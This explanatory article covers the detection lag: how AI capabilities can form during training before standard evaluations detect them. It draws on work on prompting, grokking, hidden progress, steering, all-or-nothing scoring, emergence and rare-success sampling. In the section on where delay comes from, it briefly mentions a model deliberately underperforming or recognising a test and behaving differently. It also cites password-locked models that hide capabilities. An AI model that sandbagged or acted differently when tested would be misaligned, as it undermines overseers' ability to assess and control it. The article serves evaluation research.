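# The lag between a capability arising in AI training and its detection by standard evaluations

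## What it means for a capability to exist before it is detected

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model can have such a capability for weeks or months before a test detects it. The detection lag is the interval between when a model first has a capability and when an evaluation detects it, measured in training steps, computing power or calendar time. Developers and governments tie safeguards to test results, so a safeguard that waits for a result comes late by at least the lag.

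Most of the models in question are large language models. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to calculate the probability of each possible next piece of a text. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, but the share of problems the model gets right can still change a great deal with the wording of the request.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave the arithmetic word problems of a collection called MultiArith to text-davinci-002, a model of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. With the plain question and a cue for the answer, the model got 17.7% of them right. The researchers then added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out whatever followed, and fed that text back to it with a request for the final number. The score rose to 78.7%.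 Nobody had retrained anything. Luck played no part either, because at every step the software took the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Other additions to the question gave other scores:

| Added to the MultiArith question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| Eight solved problems, answers only | 33.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
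| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| Eight solved problems with the working shown | 93.0% |

The sentence had little effect on smaller models, which suggests that it drew on something only the large model had. It also increased the computation spent on each problem, because the model wrote out its steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes "reasoning systems" that developers have since trained to produce such steps, so the 2022 prompt is now obsolete. But an evaluator who had tested text-davinci-002 only without the sentence would have reported that it could barely do school arithmetic.

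### Possessing, exhibiting and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines terms for this situation. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the skill. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because any success would come from the dictionary. A capability is hidden from someone if a suitable prompt exists but that person does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor and familiar to a user who happened to find such a prompt.

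Much depends on what counts as "reasonable". "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it clearly qualifies. The eight solved problems are less clear-cut because they show the method on problems of the same kind. When Kojima and colleagues replaced them with worked examples from a common-sense quiz, the MultiArith score was 27.0% instead of 88.2%. The original examples therefore supplied something specific to the task, if only the form of the answer, and people can disagree about whether that counts as help.

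Further training raises the same difficulty. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance, can include fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller set of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues do not count a capability as possessed if only fine-tuning brings it out, but they note that users who have the model's weights could exploit it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model's behaviour can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A handful of examples can hardly teach a difficult skill from nothing, so success after very light fine-tuning is fair evidence that most of the skill was already there. Success after training on thousands of examples is much weaker evidence.

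*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) counts a capability as present when a systematic change to the model's internal state produces the right output, even if no ordinary prompt yet does. Counting more methods of eliciting a capability gives it an earlier start date, and no fact about the model determines which methods should count. Prompts may be the relevant methods for a model available only through a company's interface, but fine-tuning should also count when anyone can download the weights.

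The success rate that counts as having a capability is also a matter of convention. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a capability as a probability, *P*(*q*), that the model solves a task *q* within a fixed computing budget. A task is out of reach when *P*(*q*) is practically zero, reliably solvable when *P*(*q*) exceeds a chosen level δ, and solved erratically in between. If δ is one half, a model that solves a task once in fifty attempts lacks the capability, but it may still be dangerous if an attacker can make fifty attempts and recognise the one that worked.

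### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in 1965, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, the knowledge or skill a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates two ways the two can differ with the example of a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists guard against misjudging people in either way, but the paper observes that language model researchers guard almost only against the first error, crediting a model with competence it lacks. Detection lag arises from the second error, treating a failed test as proof of inability.

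The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to define capability in a way that excludes both errors. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The condition about explanation is meant to rule out coincidental success. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin test for this by altering the input. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question without changing the sum should not. A model that repeats 57 on command fails when the number changes, and a model that has memorised the answers to a published test fails on questions it has not seen.

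In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir rejected the distinction between competence and performance for language models, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) takes his point to be that the weights and the preceding text fully determine the model's next-word probabilities. It replies that competence lies in the probabilities the model assigns to whole sentences, and performance in its answers to questions. Katzir's point holds for any single input, but it does little to help an evaluator, who sees the model's behaviour on a few thousand inputs and has to judge what it would do on all the others. For text-davinci-002, the plain questions and the questions with the added sentence were different inputs, and a test that contained only the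 plain ones missed the skill.

### From training to release

Finding out when in training a capability appeared requires saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. In pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model" with broad knowledge. Each training step adjusts the model's weights slightly, and the developer saves a checkpoint at intervals. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model, so a developer who keeps it can test it again a year later with methods that did not exist when the training ran.

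Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from selected examples in some domain. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct proof or working code. Developers usually alternate between these techniques and tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then integrate the model with other software and deploy it, sometimes inside the company long before public release. They keep updating it after release. A single product name can therefore cover many checkpoints, and a test result applies to only one of them.

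### The parts of a standard evaluation

A standard evaluation needs a set of tasks, a rule for judging each answer, and a prompt, the text that turns a task into an input. For longer work, the evaluator adds a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026), a textbook, calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. The evaluator also sets a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and produce per task, and combines the results into a score. For dangerous capabilities, the developer or regulator compares the score with a capability threshold, the level at which added safeguards become necessary.

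Each of these choices affects the result, so a score describes a model together with a way of running it. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat the software around it as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase. When that software becomes very elaborate, they think it more natural to speak of a new model. This distinction affects when a detection lag begins. If a scaffold written a year after release lets an old model do something new, the lag began at training if the scaffold counts as a reasonable way of using the original model, and with the scaffold if it does not.

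Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. The "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers largely to models that do well on tests but worse in practical use, partly because some had trained on the test questions. One model can score above its real ability on a public mathematics test and below it on a test of computer intrusion.

Many recent evaluations report a time horizon instead of a percentage. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by timing skilled people on tasks of many lengths, running the model on the same tasks and fitting a curve to its successes. In a simple form of that curve the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

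*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the horizon at a 50% success rate and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. The figure says nothing about how long the model itself takes, and like any other score it depends on the scaffold and the token budget.

### Measuring the lag

Three dates are enough to define a measured lag. Let *T* be the score that counts as having the capability.

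- *t*(known) is the date of the first checkpoint that reaches *T* under any method anyone knows.
- *t*(test) is the date of the first checkpoint that reaches *T* under the standard test.
- *t*(run) is the day on which someone runs the standard test on a checkpoint that passes it.

The measured lag is *t*(run) − *t*(known), and it splits into two parts:

*t*(run) − *t*(known) = [*t*(test) − *t*(known)] + [*t*(run) − *t*(test)].

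The bracket containing *t*(known) is the delay caused by a weak test, and the other is the delay caused by the testing schedule. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every week. The week 10 checkpoint is the first to pass with the best known prompt, and the week 14 checkpoint is the first to pass with the standard prompt. The developer runs the standard test in week 12, gets a fail, and runs it again in week 20, when the model passes. The lag is ten weeks, of which four are due to the test and six to the testing schedule. For eight of those weeks, the developer's latest result was a fail, even though the model tested in week 12 already had the capability and would have passed with a better prompt.

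Now suppose that a researcher later finds a better prompt that lets the week 7 checkpoint pass. The lag was thirteen weeks all along. The true starting date, *t*(true), is the date of the first checkpoint that reaches *T* under some reasonable method, whether or not anyone has found that method. Because the known methods are only some of the reasonable ones, *t*(true) can be earlier than *t*(known) but never later, so a measured lag is a minimum for the true lag.

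text-davinci-002 gives a small real example. The best of the sixteen sentences that Kojima and colleagues tried brought it to 78.7%. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reported a longer sentence, found by an automatic search, that brought the same model to 82.0%. An evaluator who allowed one added sentence and set the bar at 80% would have failed the model with the older sentence and passed it with the newer one. This is also why absence is so hard to prove. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a hard-to-find prompt that nobody has tried may always lead to a higher score.

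The minimum holds only if the success behind *t*(known) is genuine. A model will seem to have the capability too early if it has memorised the test answers or if its prompt supplies the skill. The same happens when evaluators try hundreds of prompts on a short test and keep the best score, because some prompt will do well by luck. Each of these errors makes the lag look longer than it was. The spacing of checkpoints adds a smaller uncertainty, since a capability that first appears in the week 10 checkpoint may have formed at any time after the week 9 checkpoint.

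### Where the delay comes from

Part of the delay can arise because a network may develop the mechanism for a skill before its outputs show it. Scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide partial progress, and a small set of tasks can miss a skill that succeeds only occasionally. Evaluators may use poor prompts, leave out tools, skip further training or stop the model before it has used enough computation to finish. The model may deliberately underperform, or recognise the test and behave differently. The test may also be run late, cover the wrong checkpoint or contain no task hard enough to reveal the capability.

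## How a capability can form inside a network before its outputs show it

The clearest evidence that a model can learn something before its answers show it comes from very small networks, because researchers can analyze them completely. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The network saw some of the equations during training and had to complete the others. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

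The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with about 400,000 weights. It was trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and needed close to 1 million steps to get nearly all the equations right. The researchers named this late generalisation grokking. A test on unseen equations at step 50,000 would have suggested that the network had only memorised its training data.

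The delay depended on the amount of training data. On a table of rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. On some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

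### Progress during the plateau

Accuracy alone cannot show whether anything useful happens inside a network during such a plateau. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They began by working out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives every candidate answer *c* a score of approximately

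Σ α(*k*) cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where the sum runs over five frequencies *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and α(*k*) is the weight of each. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer the five waves partly cancel, so the score is lower. To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five waves made the network much worse. Deleting everything else reduced its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by 70%.

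The researchers then re-examined training using two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the five waves, which shows how well the algorithm works alone. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed only those waves and tested the network on its training pairs. Removing the waves leaves memorised answers largely intact, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

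| Epochs (passes through the data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the algorithm grew while the test result stayed the same, because memorised answers still dominated the output. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, favoured the algorithm, which works with smaller weights than memorisation does. The test loss dropped as the memorised answers faded. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. But the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking.

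The restricted loss is a fair test of whether the network already had the capability at epoch 9,000, because deleting part of an output adds no arithmetic. But this loss kept falling during cleanup, which means the algorithm was still getting stronger. An evaluator could not have calculated the restricted loss at the time, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

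*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that networks can make progress on a task before their accuracy improves. Each network receives a string of *n* random bits and has to output whether the number of 1s in *k* particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and knowing only two of the three correct ones gives no better accuracy than a coin toss. In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly.

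The researchers' analysis found that training pushes the weights on the relevant positions slightly harder than those on other positions. In a simple case the difference is proportional to *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), or 1/*n* for three positions, so it takes many examples to have a noticeable effect. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually while accuracy was flat, and this measure could distinguish a network that was learning the rule from one that was training on noise. Random search that eventually succeeds could produce the same accuracy curve, but then some runs would have succeeded early by luck, and none did in a million trials.

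For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that the share of training time that passes before the error first falls to 49% is at least

1 − O((*n*/*k*)^(1−*k*/2)),

where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". With *k* fixed at 4, the share left for all visible progress shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The plateau is not universal, since the error of some networks with a different internal function fell steadily from the start. Nor did the researchers get any network to solve the task during its plateau. The growing weights were a precursor of the capability, and a precursor can exist well before there is anything for a better prompt to bring out.

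### A hidden capability in an image generator

Park and colleagues looked for the earliest point in training at which any method they tried could get a network to perform a task. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, guided by a description. The description was a few numbers giving the colour and size of a circle. The training data contained 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue ones. The task was to generate small blue circles, which requires changing colour and size independently. They checked the results with a separate classifier that made no errors on held-out images.

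How fast the model learned colour or size depended on what the researchers call the concept signal. If *z* is the list of concept values behind an image and G is the process that turns those values into pixels, the signal of concept *i* is

σ(*i*) = |∂G(*z*)/∂*z*(*i*)|,

the amount by which the image changes when that concept changes. A diffusion model trains by reducing its error on pixels, so a concept that alters the pixels a great deal offers more to gain. The researchers varied the signal by making the red and blue more or less similar, or the large and small circles closer in size. They measured learning speed as the inverse of the number of steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen combination, and it rose with the signal.

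The signal also determined the model's early mistakes. When size had the stronger signal, a request for a small blue circle at first produced something close to a small red one. The researchers call this concept memorisation, because the output resembles the nearest training class. They plotted colour accuracy against size accuracy during training and saw the path head towards the wrong class, then turn sharply. They suspected that the model became able to combine the two concepts at this turn, even though its images were still wrong.

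To test this they took checkpoints from five runs and compared ordinary prompting with two other methods:

- **Overprompting** asks for a more extreme colour than the one wanted. Where the ordinary blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, the researchers tried five inputs up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) and reported the best result.
- **Latent intervention** changes the model's internal code for the description. If *h* is that code, the researchers replaced it with *h*′ = *h* + α*h*(blue) − β*h*(large), which strengthens the "blue" component and weakens the "large" one. They tried four values each of α and β.

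With ordinary prompting, some runs reached about 100% accuracy after around 8,000 steps and others never did. Both alternative methods worked in all five runs from around 6,000 steps. Ordinary prompting therefore detected the capability about 2,000 steps late in some runs, a lag equal to a quarter of the training up to that point. In the others, it would have missed the capability however often someone repeated the test.

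The gap was much larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The researchers trained the model on images of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. Ordinary prompting did not succeed within 2 million steps, the entire computing budget. With latent intervention, accuracy rose near 500,000 steps, so the lag was at least 1.5 million steps.

Vague training descriptions had a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and removed the word "red" from half of the descriptions of red triangles. The model then tended to treat redness as part of being a triangle, much as a commercial image generator in the paper drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Overprompting produced blue triangles with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompting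 still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

### Whether the intervention supplies the skill

Before the transition near 6,000 steps, no method that Park and colleagues tried could produce small blue circles, although the training data already contained both small circles and blue ones. Overprompting and latent intervention then began to work at about the same step, whatever random numbers the run had started from. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making a diffusion model follow its description more closely, also became effective only after the transition. Since overprompting changes the input and latent intervention changes the internal code, their similar timing suggests that both depended on something the model had just acquired. The earlier failures are also evidence against the objection that adding "blue" and subtracting "large" simply gives the model the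 answer, because in that case the same change should have worked before the transition too.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because ordinary prompting used one input, while overprompting used the best of five and the researchers searched over sixteen combinations of strengths for the latent intervention. Some of the 2,000-step lead may come from that extra searching, but it can hardly explain the hat result, where ordinary prompting was still failing 1.5 million steps later.

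The researchers also tried to find which part of the model caused the delay. An embedding module converts the description into the internal code, and the rest of the network draws the image from that code. They took the embedding module from the end of training and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked from about the same step as the other methods, which suggests that the rest of the network could already draw the image but the model had not yet learned to connect descriptions to that ability. In other runs, the swap did not help. The swap is weaker evidence of a hidden capability than overprompting, because it adds something the model learned only later, but it is more useful for explaining where the delay came from.

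### Gradual and sudden growth

Nanda and colleagues found a mechanism that grew over thousands of epochs. Park and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly even when they intervened on the internal code. They also tested their model on a new combination of concepts, whereas grokking experiments usually test models on new examples of the same kind.

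The two patterns call for different monitoring. If a mechanism grows gradually and the developer knows what to measure, regular measurements can reveal it before the capability is usable. If it appears suddenly, there may be no warning, and the developer has to try several ways of eliciting the capability at every checkpoint. The interval between checks then matters as much as the method. If checks had been run every 5,000 steps, overprompting would first have succeeded at step 10,000, later than ordinary prompting could have succeeded in the better runs.

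A sudden result may still come from gradual changes inside the model. Park and colleagues judged success by the images produced after an intervention, and several slowly growing parts may produce a correct image only once all of them are strong enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes controlled experiments in which many components of a transformer developed gradually and together produced a sharp jump. Measuring individual components might therefore have given some warning in Park's experiments too, but the researchers would have had to know which components to follow.

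### Checkpoints of language models

Language models show the same order in some cases. Barez and colleagues describe a model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. Internal patterns that link grammatically related words formed before the model's score on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement, which indicates that they contributed to the skill and did not merely come before it. In another experiment, the circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge had plateaued, and performance then improved rapidly.

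*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap at the output end of the model, whereas Park and colleagues found one at the input end. A language model's last step is a readout, a matrix learned during training that converts the internal state into scores for the next piece of text. The researchers examined checkpoints of Pythia, a public family of language models, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract an answer from the internal state. Early in the model's training, the probes could extract task information that its outputs did not yet show. Making the readout develop earlier also closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

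This gap occurs very early in pretraining. The readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through, which would be roughly the first day of a 90-day run. The gap can mislead researchers who want to know when a skill formed, but it matters much less to developers testing a finished model.

Probes can also date a capability too early. A probe is itself a trained classifier, so some of its success may come from its own training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which studied six sizes of model at eight checkpoints each, also finds that internal representations become readable before they influence what the model does. A probe may therefore read information that plays no part yet in the model's behaviour. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares probe accuracy with a model's own answers in a task where the model has to identify which sentence researchers have disturbed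 in its internal state. The comparison includes untrained networks, and the paper says it is unclear whether probe accuracy and the model's answers follow similar paths through pretraining.

Interventions are less dependable in language models than in Park's image generator. The usual technique adds a steering vector, a fixed direction associated with a concept, to the model's internal state. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) applied it to emotions at successive checkpoints of Crystal, an open language model. Steering became effective late in training, and separately from the ability to express emotions in response to a prompt. Anger and fear became steerable before sadness, surprise and disgust, for which the results were still inconclusive at the end of training. An evaluator who relied on steering alone could therefore miss a capability that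 an ordinary prompt would reveal, the reverse of what happened with the small blue circles. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering's success varies considerably with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer of the network. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent.

The toy experiments show that a capability can exist before ordinary tests detect it, but they are little help in estimating how long the delay would be in a large model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations of concepts are simple and their data mostly synthetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables, so it is not limited to arithmetic and can be avoided there. Pretraining differs from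 these experiments in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the strength of weight decay, and according to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the quantitative results carry over to pretraining.

Nearly all the evidence that internal changes come first is also retrospective. Researchers identify a structure in the finished model and then look for it in the saved checkpoints. A developer midway through a training run has no finished model to examine, and a probe trained on one checkpoint becomes less accurate on another as the internal representations shift.

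## How scoring rules and small samples hide early progress

A model's test score can stay near zero long after a new skill has begun to improve its answers. One cause is all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a point only if every part of an answer is right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each step right independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting all 20 right is then *p*^20.

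| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

As step accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the average attempt gains three correct steps and the share of perfect attempts grows about thirtyfold. An evaluator who counts only perfect attempts sees almost no progress until step accuracy reaches 80%, and then a steep climb, even if step accuracy rose steadily. If a model must succeed on half its attempts to count as having the capability, its step accuracy must reach 96.6%.

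Tests made of short questions hide progress in a different way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model completes at a success rate *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% lets it complete a 693-step task equally often. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, even though it could complete tasks ten times as long.

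### Errors that are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of independent errors with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

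The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. When they inserted errors, accuracy fell further, except in models trained to reason in writing before they answer. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

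Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. A model that gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective step accuracy of 95%, which raises its chance of finishing the 20-step task from 12% to 36%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs of GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that had failed. A model's score on long tasks can therefore jump because it has learned to recover from mistakes, even if it makes them almost as often.

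Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes real agents' results hard to interpret. If a model gets every step right on half of its 20-step tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 90%, but it finishes 51% of the tasks, compared with 12% if its accuracy were 90% on every task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. The agent's time horizon at 80% success should then be about a third of its horizon at 50%, but METR had measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve does not establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own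 constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The formula *p*^20 explains why strict scores jump, but it is a poor predictor of a real agent's score on a long task.

### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported cases came from the scoring. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the average loss per token tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model has *N* weights and its loss is (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* a positive constant and α negative, its chance of getting all *k* tokens of an answer right is roughly

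exp(−*k*(*N*/*c*)^α).

For a 20-token answer, a per-token loss of 0.2 gives 2% accuracy. Halving the loss once raises accuracy to 14%, a second halving raises it to 37%, and a third to 61%. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When an answer had four or five digits and every digit had to be right, accuracy jumped at the largest model sizes. When the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model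 scored above chance under the strict rule.

On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point only if the model rated the right option as the most probable. Image classifiers that had improved smoothly also seemed to gain an ability suddenly when researchers changed the scoring rule to require several correct classifications in a row for a point.

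Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of genuine emergence, and later experiments found cases that their argument does not cover. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer, a continuous measure. Performance on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions, still stayed at chance and then rose. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed three models of different sizes through pretraining. On MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, all three scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the right option also began to rise only around that point.

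One continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier in Du's experiment. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, so lower is better. But a model can improve its score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts 100% on a random option averages 1.5, while a model that puts 25% on each gets 0.75. A smooth curve may therefore show only that the model has become less confident in its guesses.

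*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports another kind of jump that remains when the metric changes. Small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training fell into two groups on an addition task, even when their worst error was measured on a continuous scale. In Barez and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

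A jump that comes from the metric can still matter to an evaluator. Someone who needs a working exploit gains nothing from one that is almost right, and Snell and colleagues point out that the outcome of interest may itself be all-or-nothing. A continuous score can give warning before the strict score moves, but Du's results show that on some tasks it does not, because the probability of the right answer is also flat. The method also requires a known right answer. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so the probability a model gives to one of them does not measure how often it would write a working program.

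### Successes too rare for the sample

All-or-nothing scoring conceals how close a model is to completing a task. A small sample can also miss a task the model already completes occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model solves a task in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who samples 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success, and one who samples 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

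| True success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | About 300,000 |

A run of failures therefore sets only an upper limit on the success rate. As a rule of thumb, after *n* failures the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 failures. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. At 90% accuracy per step, the model in the 20-step example has a more than 90% chance of finishing the task at least once in 20 attempts.

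Extra attempts help only if they can produce different answers. Evaluators looking for rare successes therefore have to sample tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one as Kojima and colleagues did.

Even then, attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An average success rate of one in 1,000 could mean the model always solves one task in 1,000 and never solves the rest. Repeating the other 999 would then produce no successes, and the evaluator would need a greater variety of tasks. When success rates differ between tasks, the formula overstates the chance of finding a success on a task chosen at random, so the numbers of attempts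 in the table are minimums.

### Sampling until a success

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates. It generates answers to a question and checks each one until *r* of them have passed. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. The researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 attempts if the model had not succeeded. A model with a success rate of one in 100,000 would still fail all 100,000 attempts 37% of the time. Such a small *r* also makes the estimate too high on average. With *r* = 1 and a true rate of one in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven in 1,000. The method is therefore better at showing that a model can succeed than at measuring how often it does.

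Hu and colleagues trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion weights. The small models scored zero on some tasks in conventional tests, but PassUntil detected success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. The researchers used results from models with up to 1.5 billion weights to predict that the largest would score 5.987% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and it scored 5.990%. Other predictions were less accurate. On a task of naming films from emoji, they predicted 0.31%, which was 19% higher than the actual 0.26%.

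On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success grew faster with model size than the formula behind these predictions allows. On the other three, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded within the cap. Hu and colleagues proved that if success at each step of a task follows the formula, success at the whole task cannot keep growing faster than the formula allows, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on this idea fitted the results well, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

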